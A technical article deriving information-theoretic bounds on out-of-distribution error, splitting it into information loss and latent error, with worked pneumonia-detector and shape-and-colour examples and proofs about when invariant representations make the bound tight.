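# Information-theoretic bounds on out-of-distribution error, and when an invariant representation makes them tight

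## Distribution shift, environments and the quantities that measure them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data people later use it on. Good performance on held-out examples predicts good performance in use only if both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution. Often they do not, because the data come from a different hospital, country or year. Researchers in domain generalization look for models whose predictions stay accurate under such changes. Some of them use entropy, KL divergence and mutual information, all from information theory, to measure the change and set an upper limit (a bound) on the resulting error. The bounds depend on the representation, the reduced form of the input that a model uses to make its prediction. The main question is what a researcher gains by choosing a representation whose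 relation to the label is the same in every setting.

### A pneumonia detector at a new hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University network.

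Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than in the NIH data (1.2%). A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A second network could identify the hospital from the image, correctly classifying 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital.

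So much of the model's AUC of 0.931 came from recognizing the hospital. The same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana seems to reflect the loss of a shortcut rather than a general failure. Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling the training data. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much wider than the uncertainty.

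Some models lose less than this. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance at outside institutions in all six studies it covered. Specificity fell from 94% to 70% in one study, while the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 in another.

The same weakness appears in pathology foundation models, which are larger networks pretrained on tissue images and now used as the first stage of diagnostic systems. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that every one strongly encodes the medical centre an image came from. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on six such models, increased the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data, and tested on data without the correlation.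 Accuracy fell as the correlation grew, and a standard correction for centre effects lowered the study's overall robustness score in 34 of 48 configurations. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the robustness index of every model it covers, by between 0.048 and 0.366.

### Environments, encoders and classifiers

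An environment e is a set of conditions under which someone collected data. Each environment has its own joint distribution p(x,y|e) of inputs x and labels y. In the pneumonia case, the obvious environments are hospitals, but we could also treat departments within a hospital as separate environments. Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department of Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and that a network could tell the two departments apart without error.

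In these models, an encoder turns the input x into a representation z, and a classifier turns z into a probability for each label, q(y|z). In a neural network, z is typically the list of activations at some inner layer. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of cows and camels to illustrate the hope behind this design. Cows mostly stand on grass in pictures from Ireland, but many stand in city streets in pictures from India. An encoder that kept the animal and dropped the background would leave the classifier with no misleading information to use.

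The letter p stands for true distributions and q for the model's predictions. If the encoder is deterministic, the prediction q(y|x) is q(y|z) at the z that x produces. If the encoder adds random noise, q(y|x) is the average of q(y|z) over the values of z that x can produce. In both cases the encoder's only input is x, so z depends on the label and the environment only through x.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

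Entropy is the average surprise in a random variable:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. The pneumonia label has an entropy of 0.642 nats at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, but only 0.065 nats at NIH, where the rate is 1.2% and guessing "no" is nearly always right.

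KL divergence measures how far a prediction q lies from the truth p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur under p. If a forecaster with no X-ray to look at uses NIH's rate of 1.2% at Mount Sinai, where the rate is 34.2%, the expected log loss rises by 0.878 nats per patient. Using 34.2% at NIH raises it by only 0.361 nats, so the order of the two arguments matters.

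For predictions that depend on an input, one averages the divergence over inputs drawn from the true distribution. The out-of-distribution error is this average in the test environment, from the true p(y|x) to the model's q(y|x). The more familiar cross-entropy loss is this error plus H(y|x), the average entropy of y given x, which is noise that no model could remove. H(y|x) is unknown for real images, so researchers can measure the cross-entropy but know the error only up to that constant.

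Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one variable when another becomes known:

I(x;y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

Mutual information is also the KL divergence from the joint distribution p(x,y) to the product p(x)p(y), so it is never negative and is zero exactly when x and y are independent. Suppose we draw X-rays in equal numbers from Mount Sinai and NIH. The pooled pneumonia rate is 17.7%, which gives the diagnosis an entropy of 0.467 nats. Given the hospital, the entropy is the average of 0.642 nats at Mount Sinai and 0.065 at NIH, or 0.354. Knowing the hospital therefore provides 0.113 nats of information about the diagnosis, even without the X-ray.

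Conditional mutual information is the same drop with a third variable already in hand:

I(x;y|z) = H(y|z) − H(y|x,z)

When z is a representation of x, I(x;y|z) is the information loss, which is the information about the label y that x contains and z does not. Suppose the input x consists of two fair coins, a and b, the label is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, and the encoder keeps only a. The input determines the label, but a alone gives no information about it, so I(x;y|z) is the full 0.693 nats. The coin b also gives no information by itself but determines the label once a is known, so conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it.

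### The chain rule and the data processing inequality

The proofs about representations rest largely on one identity, the chain rule:

I(ab;c) = I(a;c) + I(b;c|a)

The information that a pair (a,b) gives about c equals the information a gives about c, plus what b adds once a is known. This follows from the factorisation p(a,b|c) = p(a|c) p(b|a,c), since the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

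Applied to an encoder, the chain rule gives a second result. Expand the information that x and z together hold about y, once in each order:

I(x;y) + I(z;y|x) = I(z;y) + I(x;y|z)

Because z depends only on x, it adds nothing to x, and I(z;y|x) = 0. What remains is

I(x;y|z) = I(x;y) − I(z;y)

The left side of the identity cannot be negative, so I(z;y) ≤ I(x;y). This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing the input cannot create information about the label. The left side is the information loss, the exact amount by which I(z;y) falls short of I(x;y). Each of these terms is defined for a single distribution, so an encoder that loses no information in the training hospitals may still lose some in Indiana.

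### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let t mark where an example comes from, with t = 1 for training data and t = 0 for test data. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure distribution shift as I(xy;t), the information that an input and its label together hold about their origin. If training and test data have the same distribution, it is zero. The chain rule splits it:

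I(xy;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t|x)

The first term measures covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, and the second measures concept shift, a change in the distribution of the label given the input. A hospital with older patients produces covariate shift if a given X-ray still implies the same probability of pneumonia, while a hospital that labels by a looser standard produces concept shift. Zech and colleagues suspected both at Mount Sinai, where most X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and where the labelling procedure counted an X-ray as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

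These numbers depend on how much weight the training and test data get, and I(xy;t) cannot exceed H(t). Concept shift cannot exceed H(t|x), the uncertainty about an example's origin that remains after seeing the input, which is zero if the input reveals the origin. When NIH and Mount Sinai data are mixed in equal proportions, the error rate of the hospital-recognising network puts this remaining uncertainty below 0.005 nats. The concept shift between the two is therefore also below 0.005 nats, although the hospital alone provides 0.113 nats of information about the diagnosis. Almost the whole difference counts as covariate shift. A concept shift near zero is therefore no reassurance when the two sets of inputs barely overlap, because there are hardly any shared inputs at which to compare labels. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats point-by-point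 definitions of concept shift as ill-defined in this case. It compares labels at pairs of training and test inputs matched by optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, extend the split to any number of environments and apply it again after the encoder:

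I(zy;e) = I(z;e) + I(y;e|z)

The last term is latent concept shift, the change in the label distribution given the representation. When t only distinguishes training data from test data, this term is I(y;t|z). An encoder can create latent concept shift where the inputs had none, depending on which information it discards. In the two-coin case, suppose b is 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test. The label is the same function of both coins throughout, so I(y;t|x) = 0. But if the encoder keeps only a, the classifier has a feature that matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. With equal weights on training and test, I(y;t|z) is 0.368 nats.

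### Invariant and sufficient representations

A representation z is invariant if the label distribution given z is the same in every environment, so that I(y;e|z) = 0. It is sufficient in a given environment if it loses no label information there, so that I(x;y|z) = 0. Neither property implies the other. Using the whole input as the representation is always sufficient, but it is not invariant under any concept shift between environments. If the label distribution is the same in every environment, a constant representation is invariant even though it keeps no information about the label.

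The literature uses "sufficiency" for both conditions. Federici and colleagues use it for I(y;e|z) = 0, which means that the environment adds no information about the label once z is known. They follow the fairness literature, where e is a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity and the condition requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. Benger and Ligett, who study its trade-off with other fairness criteria, also use the word this way. A year earlier, in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020), Federici, Dutta and colleagues had used it for I(x;y|z) = 0, which means that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once z is known. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses the same definition. From here on, "sufficient" refers only to I(x;y|z) = 0.

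"Invariant" also has more than one meaning. Some methods aim for I(z;e) = 0, so that the representation has the same distribution in every environment. Federici and colleagues call this independence, and it does not guarantee that the label distribution given z is the same across environments. Kamath and colleagues call a representation invariant if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For a binary label and the usual losses, this means that the label probability given z is the same in any two environments, at every z that occurs in both.

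Invariance always refers to a particular set of environments. When the choice of training and test data depends only on the environment, Federici and colleagues show that I(y;t|z) ≤ I(y;e|z), so an invariant representation has no latent concept shift between training and test. This guarantee requires the test environment to be in the set. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the animal perfectly in every training environment but fails for a cow on a beach.

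### The shape-and-colour example

We can compute all these quantities by hand for a small prediction problem with two features. The input x consists of a shape s and a colour c, and the shape, the colour and the label y are each 0 or 1. The shape takes each value with probability 0.5, and the label equals the shape with probability 0.75. The colour equals the label with a probability that depends on the environment. Shape and colour are independent given the label.

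| Environment | Share of training data | Probability that s = y | Probability that c = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Second training environment | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Test environment | none | 0.75 | 0.1 |

The probability of any combination is the product of ½ for the label, 0.75 or 0.25 for the shape, and the environment's probability for the colour. For instance, s = c = y = 1 has probability ½ × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.3375 in the first training environment. In the pooled training data, the colour equals the label with probability 0.85.

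The numbers come from Coloured MNIST, a task with tinted handwritten digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits in this way. The colour reversal makes it a concept shift problem. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant with only covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes.

The original version has both covariate shift and concept shift. Shape and colour are each a fair coin in every environment, so neither alone is informative about which environment an example came from. But they match in 67.5% of training inputs and only 30% of test inputs, which is a covariate shift of 0.064 nats when the three environments are weighted equally. Federici and colleagues calculate a concept shift of 0.219 nats, which brings the total to 0.283 nats. The concept shift comes from reversals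 in the likely label. For example, when shape and colour are both 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.94 in the pooled training data and 0.25 at test.

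## Proof: the error splits into lost information and latent error

A model can do badly in a new environment because its encoder discarded something useful or because its classifier misreads what the encoder kept. Federici and colleagues prove that nothing else can go wrong. Their Proposition 2 puts a ceiling on the out-of-distribution error, which this section calls the test error for short:

test error ≤ I_test(x;y|z) + D(p_test(y|z)‖q(y|z))

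I_test(x;y|z) is the information loss in the test environment. The divergence after it is the latent error, which measures how far the classifier's prediction at each z is from the true label distribution at that z. Only one of the proof's two steps uses an inequality, and the two sides of the bound are equal when the encoder is deterministic.

### Jensen's inequality and noisy encoders

Let E_test stand for an average over test inputs, their labels and any noise in the encoder. The test error is then

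test error = E_test[log p_test(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

The first step replaces q(y|x), the model's prediction from the input, with q(y|z), the classifier's prediction from one value of the representation. With a noisy encoder, q(y|x) is an average of q(y|z) over several values of z. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The function −log is convex, so

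−log q(y|x) ≤ average over z of [−log q(y|z)]

and therefore

test error ≤ E_test[log p_test(y|x) − log q(y|z)]

A deterministic encoder produces only one z for each input. The average then has a single member, and the two sides are the same.

To compute the gap in the shape-and-colour example, suppose the encoder reports the correct shape 90% of the time and the wrong shape otherwise. The reported shape matches the label with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, so a well-fitted classifier gives probability 0.7 to the label that z indicates. Averaged over the encoder's noise, the model gives probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 to the label that matches the true shape. When that label is correct, the averaged prediction has a loss of −log 0.66 = 0.416 nats, while the separate predictions have an average loss of 0.441 nats. When it is wrong, the losses are 1.079 and 1.119 nats.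 Averaged over all test examples, the bound exceeds the error by about 0.03 nats.

This gap exists only if the model averages its predictions. If it instead draws one z for each input and predicts from that alone, its expected loss is exactly E_test[−log q(y|z)], so Proposition 2 is an equality even when the encoder is noisy.

### Dividing the remainder into two terms

The second step adds and subtracts log p_test(y|z), the log of the true label probability given the representation:

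E_test[log p_test(y|x) − log q(y|z)] = E_test[log p_test(y|x) − log p_test(y|z)] + E_test[log p_test(y|z) − log q(y|z)]

The last average is the latent error by definition, since it compares the true label distribution given z with the classifier's prediction at the same z, over the values of z that test inputs produce.

The average before it is a difference of two entropies, H_test(y|z) − H_test(y|x). Adding and subtracting H_test(y) turns this into a difference of two amounts of information, which is the information loss:

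H_test(y|z) − H_test(y|x) = I_test(x;y) − I_test(z;y) = I_test(x;y|z)

The final equality is the chain-rule identity from the previous section, applied to the test distribution alone, and it requires I_test(z;y|x) = 0. *Domain Feature Collapse* builds this condition into its definition of a representation by requiring any randomness in z to be independent of every other variable in the problem. An encoder that also took the patient's discharge notes as input would break the condition. If those notes revealed the diagnosis, H_test(y|z) would be zero and the computed loss would be −H_test(y|x), which is negative.

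This completes the proof, which assumes nothing about how the test environment relates to the training environments or how the model was trained. The encoder affects both terms, while the classifier affects only the latent error.

### Four encoders for the shape-and-colour example

We consider four deterministic encoders for the example: one keeps both features, one keeps only the colour, one keeps only the shape, and one keeps nothing. We pair each encoder with the best classifier for the pooled training data, q(y|z) = p_train(y|z). The latent error on the training data is then zero, so the training error is all information loss.

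| Encoder keeps | Training error | Test information loss | Test latent error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 | 0 | 1.105 | 1.105 |
| Colour only | 0.068 | 0.049 | 1.399 | 1.447 |
| Shape only | 0.208 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| No features | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 |

All figures are in nats, rounded separately, so a sum can differ in the last digit.

We can check the first row by splitting the test inputs by whether shape and colour match. In the 30% where they match, the label equals the colour with probability 0.25, but the model, following the pooled training data, predicts 0.944. The divergence is 1.620 nats. In the 70% where they don't match, the true probability is 0.036, the model predicts 0.654, and the divergence is 0.884 nats. The weighted average is 1.105 nats.

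In the colour-only row, the label equals the colour with probability 0.1 at test, but the classifier predicts a probability of 0.85, so the latent error is 0.1 log(0.1/0.85) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.15) = 1.399 nats. The entropy of the label is 0.325 nats given the colour and 0.277 given both features, so the colour-only encoder loses 0.049 nats of information. The entropy given only the shape is 0.562 nats, so the shape-only encoder loses 0.286. Both losses are calculated from unrounded entropies. The shape-only encoder has zero latent error because the shape equals the label with probability 0.75 in every environment.

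The encoders that do best in training do worst at test. A model that ignores its input and always predicts 50% has a test error of 0.417, less than half that of the model with both features. Information loss alone would also be a poor guide to test error, since the colour-only encoder loses far less information at test than the shape-only one. Colour carries more information about the label at test (0.368 nats) than in training (0.270 nats), but the classifier associates each colour with the label that is less likely at test.

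The two models that use colour make the same decisions, because the model with both features still follows the colour when shape and colour disagree. Both are therefore right on 85% of training examples and 10% of test examples. They differ in confidence. A conflicting shape lowers the two-feature model's confidence in the colour from 0.85 to 0.654, and the features conflict on most test examples. This lower confidence accounts for the difference between 1.105 and 1.447.

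Keeping only the shape beats keeping both features only if the relationship between colour and label changes enough between training and test. With everything else unchanged, the model with both features would have a lower test error than the shape-only model if the colour agreed with the label in more than about 70% of test examples. With agreement of 80% or 90%, as in the two training environments, discarding the colour would increase the error.

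### What training controls

The same argument works for the training data. If we add back the label noise H_train(y|x), we get an expression for the loss that people actually minimise, with the cross-entropy computed from z:

training cross-entropy = H_train(y|x) + I_train(x;y|z) + D(p_train(y|z)‖q(y|z))

The latent error cannot be negative, so the information loss in training is at most the cross-entropy minus the noise:

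I_train(x;y|z) ≤ training cross-entropy − H_train(y|x)

Federici and colleagues derive this inequality and show that it becomes an equality when the classifier predicts the true training probabilities. For the colour-only encoder, the training cross-entropy is 0.4227 nats and the noise is 0.3545, and the difference is the 0.068 in the table. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore forces the encoder to keep whatever helped predict labels in training.

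The inequality works in only one direction, so a high cross-entropy does not prove that the encoder has lost information. The classifier may not use all the information it receives. For example, an encoder that keeps both features loses no information, but if the classifier always predicts 50%, the cross-entropy is still 0.693 nats. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) makes the related point that cross-entropy is a better proxy for the label information in a network's final output than for that in the hidden layer below it.

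The test environment has no corresponding inequality. Suppose we change the example so that the colour is an exact copy of the shape in training and a fair coin at test, while the label still equals the shape with probability 0.75. In training, an encoder that keeps only the colour loses no information, and the training error is zero. At test, the same encoder loses all 0.131 nats of information that the input holds about the label. The classifier still predicts from the colour as it did in training, which adds a latent error of 0.144 nats, for a total of 0.275 nats. The relation between shape and label is the same in both environments, but shape and colour never disagreed in training, so an encoder that kept only the shape would have done equally well there.

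Conversely, a feature can look dispensable in training and turn out to be the only one that matters. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a regression problem with this structure. A cause x₁ has variance σ², the target y equals x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second input x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. When σ² = 10, the best linear predictor puts a weight of 10/11 on x₂, which is an effect of y, and only 1/11 on the cause x₁.

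The information loss explains these weights. For Gaussian variables, it is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of y given the encoder's output to its variance given both x₁ and x₂. When σ² = 10, the variance of y is 10 given x₁, 0.952 given x₂ and 0.909 given both. An encoder that keeps only x₁ therefore loses ½ log 11 = 1.20 nats, while one that keeps only x₂ loses 0.023, so any method that minimises training cross-entropy will keep x₂.

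But the paper's set of possible environments includes one that fixes x₂ at a million. In that environment x₂ carries no information, so the encoder that keeps only x₁ loses none. The model with a weight of 10/11 on x₂ predicts values around 909,000 for a target that usually lies between −10 and 10.

### A floor under training error plus test error

A good encoder cannot always rescue a model that has to serve in both environments. Federici and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, if the label distribution given the input has changed, no model predicts well both before and after the change:

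training error + test error ≥ I(y;t|x) / (1 − α)

Here I(y;t|x) is the concept shift between training and test, and α is the fraction of the combined data in the smaller of the two sets. Since α is at most one half, the floor is between one and two times the concept shift.

For the proof, mix the training and test data, and let w be the training share. Let p(y|x) be the label distribution given x in the mixture, without regard to origin. For any model q, adding and subtracting log p(y|x) gives

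log p(y|x,t) − log q(y|x) = [log p(y|x,t) − log p(y|x)] + [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

Now average over the mixture. The left side becomes the two errors weighted by their shares. The first bracket becomes I(y;t|x), because it measures how much the origin adds to a prediction already based on x. The second bracket becomes the divergence from the mixture to the model:

w × training error + (1 − w) × test error = I(y;t|x) + D(p(y|x)‖q(y|x))

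The divergence cannot be negative, so the weighted sum is at least I(y;t|x). Neither weight exceeds 1 − α, so replacing both with 1 − α cannot lower the sum. Dividing by 1 − α then gives the proposition.

No encoder appears in this argument, so the floor holds for every representation and every way of training.

A model that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of zero, so its test error alone must be at least as large as the floor. Fitting perfectly here means learning the true training probabilities, such as 0.944 for an input whose shape and colour match, rather than memorising the training labels. A large enough network with unlimited training data would achieve this. If those probabilities are different at test, the model is wrong there because it learned the training probabilities correctly, and more data from the same training environments will not help.

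In the shape-and-colour example, two of the three equally weighted environments are for training, so the training share is 2/3 and α is 1/3. The concept shift is 0.219 nats, so the floor is 0.219 / (2/3) = 0.33 nats. The model with both features has a sum of 0 + 1.105 = 1.105 nats, more than three times the floor.

Much of that slack comes from replacing both weights with 1 − α. For a model with no training error, the weighted equation gives the stronger result that the test error is at least I(y;t|x) divided by the test share, or 0.656 nats here. The remaining 0.449 nats come from the divergence between the mixture and the model.

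The floor also depends on the shares, which describe how we combine the data for the calculation and do not affect a model's error in either environment. With equal shares, the concept shift is 0.246 nats and the floor rises to 0.492. No higher floor is possible, because a model that predicts the equal mixture reaches it exactly. The shape-only model comes very close, with errors of 0.208 in training and 0.286 at test, which sum to 0.494. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers. The colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, an average of 47.5%, so across the two environments combined it is of little use for predicting the label.

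The floor can also be close to zero when a model performs badly, because the concept shift is tiny whenever training and test inputs barely overlap. Between NIH and Mount Sinai, the floor is below 0.01 nats. In the case where the colour always matched the shape in training, the concept shift and the floor are both zero, although the colour-only model had a test error of 0.275. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses a version of optimal transport to define a concept shift that researchers can estimate from samples even when the inputs barely overlap.

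### What the equality leaves unknown

For a deterministic encoder, Proposition 2 gives the test error exactly, but using it to predict that error requires labels from the test environment, because both terms depend on how labels are distributed there. Unlabelled X-rays from a new hospital would show how often each value of z occurs, but not how often patients with that value have pneumonia. If z is the whole input, the information loss is zero and the latent error equals the test error.

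A hospital with labelled test data can measure the model's cross-entropy directly, but the decomposition still helps it find the source of the error. If the hospital keeps the encoder fixed and refits only the classifier, with enough data to find the best one, the cross-entropy falls by exactly the latent error. For the colour-only model it would fall by 1.399 nats, from 1.724 to 0.325, so nearly all of the excess error lay in the classifier. The shape-only model's cross-entropy would stay at 0.562 nats, and only a new encoder could improve it. Separating its 0.286 nats of information loss from the label noise is harder, because that requires H_test(y|x), which is unknown for real images.

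Other bounds on the test error also contain a term that depends on the unseen environment. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the test error by the largest error in any training environment, plus an estimation error, plus a penalty for the shift. A researcher can measure the training error. But the penalty grows with the distance between the causal mechanisms of the test and training environments, so its size is unknown without studying the test environment or making an assumption about it.

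In the example, a researcher can see that colour is the less stable feature by comparing the two training environments, but not after pooling their data. For this reason, *Invariant Risk Minimization* criticises the common practice of shuffling data from different sources. Even when the environments are kept separate, a drop in the colour's agreement with the label from 90% to 80% does not imply a drop to 10%. To infer the larger drop, a researcher has to assume something about which features stay stable in unobserved environments.

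## Proof: when an invariant representation makes the bound tight

If a representation is invariant, the label distribution given z is the same in training and at test. A classifier that has learned the right probability for some z in training therefore still has it right at test, and the only error left is the information loss. Federici and colleagues prove a more general result in their Propositions 3 and 4 that also covers roughly invariant representations. One constant in their result needs correcting, and the result applies to KL divergence only if the classifier's probabilities are not too close to zero.

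### Proposition 3: from training labels to test labels

Suppose the classifier's prediction at some z is close to the training labels there, and the training labels are close to the test labels. We would like to conclude that the prediction is close to the test labels. KL divergence doesn't allow this step because it has no triangle inequality. Federici and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint m = ½p + ½q:

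JSD(p,q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

This divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 = 0.693 nats, and its square root does obey the triangle inequality.

Take all the examples that share one value of z, and let I_z(y;t) be the mutual information among them between the label and the training-or-test marker t. The average of I_z(y;t) over z is the latent concept shift I(y;t|z). Proposition 3, with square roots taken on both sides, is

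√JSD(p_test(y|z), q(y|z)) ≤ √(I_z(y;t) / 2α) + √(½ D(p_train(y|z)‖q(y|z)))

The proof starts from the triangle inequality, with the training labels as the stop on the way from the test labels to the classifier:

√JSD(p_test, q) ≤ √JSD(p_test, p_train) + √JSD(p_train, q)

The distance between the training labels and the classifier is easier to bound. Expanding the logarithms gives JSD(p_train,q) = ½ D(p_train‖q) − D(m‖q), where m is now the midpoint of p_train and q. Since D(m‖q) cannot be negative, JSD(p_train,q) is at most ½ D(p_train‖q).

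For the distance between the test labels and the training labels, we write I_z(y;t) as a weighted sum. It adds the divergence from the test labels to the mixture of all labels at this z and the divergence from the training labels to the same mixture. The weights are the shares of test and training examples at this z. Let α(z) be the smaller share. Replacing both weights with α(z) cannot increase the sum, and neither can replacing the mixture with the midpoint, which minimises the unweighted sum. What is left is 2α(z) × JSD(p_test, p_train), so

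JSD(p_test, p_train) ≤ I_z(y;t) / 2α(z)

### The constant depends on z

Proposition 3, as printed, uses α, the overall fraction of the combined data in the smaller of the two sets. The proof requires α(z) at a fixed z, and α(z) can differ greatly from α.

Suppose training and test data have equal shares, so α = 0.5. The value z = 1 occurs in 99% of training examples and 1% of test examples. At z = 1 the label is always 0 in training and always 1 at test, and the classifier has learned the training labels perfectly. The label then determines whether an example with z = 1 comes from training or test, so I_z(y;t) is the entropy of a 99-to-1 split, 0.056 nats. The printed bound is 0.056 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.056 nats. The true divergence is 0.693 nats, the largest possible value, because the classifier is wrong on every test example with z = 1. With α(z) = 0.01 the bound becomes 2.8 nats, which is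 correct but uninformative.

The printed constant is right when z is equally frequent in training and test data. This holds for colour in the shape-and-colour example, where each colour has probability 1/2 in every environment. Training has two of the three environments, so α and α(z) are both 1/3. For the colour-only encoder with the best training classifier, the latent concept shift is 0.283 nats, and the bound is 0.283 / (2/3) = 0.424. The true Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.318. If we give training and test data equal shares, the bound is also 0.318, because the mixture is then the midpoint and the proof introduces no slack.

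### Back to KL divergence

The latent error is a KL divergence, which can be large even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small. Suppose patients with a certain z have pneumonia 1% of the time and the classifier assigns pneumonia a probability of one in a billion. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats and the KL divergence is 0.151 nats. If the classifier's probability falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is still 0.0035, but the KL divergence rises to 2.25. At a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite.

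Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, describe the same problem for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large. An upper bound on the KL divergence requires some restriction on the probabilities, such as a minimum value for q.

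A limit on the ratio r = p_test(y|z)/q(y|z) is enough. Both divergences are averages, weighted by q, of a function of r:

- KL divergence averages r log r + 1 − r.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence averages ½[r log r − (1 + r) log((1 + r)/2)].

The quotient of the KL function and the Jensen–Shannon function increases with r. It is 2.9 at r = 0 and approaches 4 as r approaches 1. If M is the largest ratio that occurs, the KL divergence is at most K(M) times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where K(M) is the quotient at r = M. K(M) grows slowly, from 5.8 for M = 6 to 11.2 for M = 100 and 37 for M = 1,000,000.

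For the colour-only encoder, M = 0.9/0.15 = 6. Multiplying the bound of 0.424 nats by 5.8 gives 2.46 nats. The true latent error is 1.399, so the guarantee is valid but loose.

Federici and colleagues give this argument in an appendix, where the inequality is printed the wrong way round. They also derive a bound using total variation distance, but its final factor should be √2, not the printed 1/√2. For example, if the label is always 1 and the classifier gives it a probability of 50%, the KL divergence is 0.693 nats, which exceeds the printed formula's limit of 0.455 but not the corrected limit of 0.911.

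A classifier that gives every label a probability of at least a has M ≤ 1/a. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* needs a similar restriction because its bound requires the loss to change at a limited rate. Binary cross-entropy meets this requirement when predictions stay between a and 1 − a, but its rate of change with respect to the prediction can be as large as 1/a, which is 100 when a is 1%.

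### Proposition 4: from environments to training and test

Proposition 3 leaves the latent concept shift I(y;t|z) to control. Proposition 4 relates it to variation between environments. It assumes that whether an example belongs to the training or the test data depends only on its environment and on chance. Expanding the information that t and e together give about the label, once in each order, gives

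I(y;t|z) + I(y;e|z,t) = I(y;e|z) + I(y;t|z,e)

Given the environment, t contains no further information about the label, so the last term is zero. Since I(y;e|z,t) cannot be negative,

I(y;t|z) ≤ I(y;e|z)

If someone also selected examples by their labels, for instance by sending only confirmed cases to the test set, I(y;t|z,e) could be positive and the result would fail.

For the colour-only encoder, I(y;e|z) is 0.289 nats across all three environments, slightly more than the latent concept shift of 0.283 nats. But a researcher who had only the two training environments would measure just 0.010 nats. For the shape encoder, I(y;e|z) is zero in both cases.

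Federici and colleagues therefore state two conditions for using Proposition 4. An invariant representation must exist, and invariance across the training environments must extend to the test environment. The second condition fails for the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. An encoder that keeps the background has I_train(y;e|z) equal to zero, so no penalty on this term can make the encoder discard the background.

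### Under exact invariance, only the frequencies of z matter

When the representation is exactly invariant, we can skip the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let d(z) be the KL divergence from the true label distribution at z to the classifier's prediction there. By invariance, d(z) is the same number in training and at test. The latent training error averages d(z) with the training frequencies of z, and the latent test error averages it with the test frequencies. Changing the weights multiplies the average by at most the largest ratio between them:

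latent test error ≤ ρ × latent training error, where ρ = sup p_test(z)/p_train(z)

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. Together with the split of the test error, this gives

test error ≤ I_test(x;y|z) + ρ × latent training error

If the classifier matches the training probabilities exactly and ρ is finite, the product is zero. The test error then equals I_test(x;y|z), so the bound is tight, except for the Jensen gap that arises when a model averages its predictions over a noisy encoder.

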